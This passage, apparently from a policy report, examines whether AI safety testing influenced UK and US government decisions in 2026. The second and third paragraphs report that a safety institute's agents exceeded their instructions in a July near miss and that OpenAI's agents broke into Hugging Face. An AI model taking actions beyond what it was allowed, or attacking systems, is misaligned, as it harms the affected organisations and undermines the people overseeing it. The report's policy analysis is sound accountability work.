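Narayan (2026) announced the second, larger decision to Parliament on 12 October 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The government would use frontier AI to strengthen more of its own computer systems, and would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It would also consider changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as a way to identify and report near misses.

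Narayan's statement cites no specific finding from the institute, though his warning about agents that act beyond their instructions seems to match the July incident well. That incident was a near miss, in which the institute's agents exceeded their instructions without causing lasting harm. The institute's report on it came out about two months before the statement, early enough to have influenced him. The statement praises the institute's testing in general and names the institute as one of the bodies helping to plan the response.

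OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the same month, which was an equally good reason to act. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about that attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, but didn't mention the institute's own incident. Narayan was also already saying in September that countries must build up their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). The institute's July incident probably added to the pressure, but the public evidence can't separate its effect from that of the OpenAI attack.

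The decision to strengthen government systems has a much clearer origin. Narayan's statement cites two pilot projects that used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Experts in the Government Cyber Unit had been testing the technology on real government systems, and the minister extended the programme after seeing these results. This is the statement's best-documented case of technical work leading to a decision, and a different team of government specialists did the work. Their job was easier in one respect, because a pilot leads naturally to a choice between stopping and expanding, while a test of someone else's model often leaves ministers to work out what they could do about it.

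### Where the proof is missing

The most forceful government action against a frontier model in 2026 is harder to trace. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the American government barred foreigners from using it. The stated reasons included a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The University of Surrey reports that the Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and that the company, which could not separate out its foreign users in time, switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July.

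There is no public proof that a test result about weak safeguards prompted the order. One could have, since the American testing centre is part of the same department, but the centre reportedly had only a marginal role in the decision. The case also complicates the usual complaint about voluntary testing, because the department could not make Anthropic submit a model for testing but could use export controls to stop the company from releasing one abroad. A government may therefore have the power to act on test findings without involving its testers in how that power is used.

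It is hard to tell whether the tests influence policy, partly because a classified briefing can change a decision without leaving a public record. A lack of public proof therefore doesn't show that the tests had no effect. A practice from British aviation could partly solve this problem. When accident investigators make a safety recommendation, the organisation that receives it has to reply and say what it will do. If ministers and developers replied to the institute's main findings in the same way, with sensitive details removed, MPs could compare the dates and reasons instead of inferring them from speeches.
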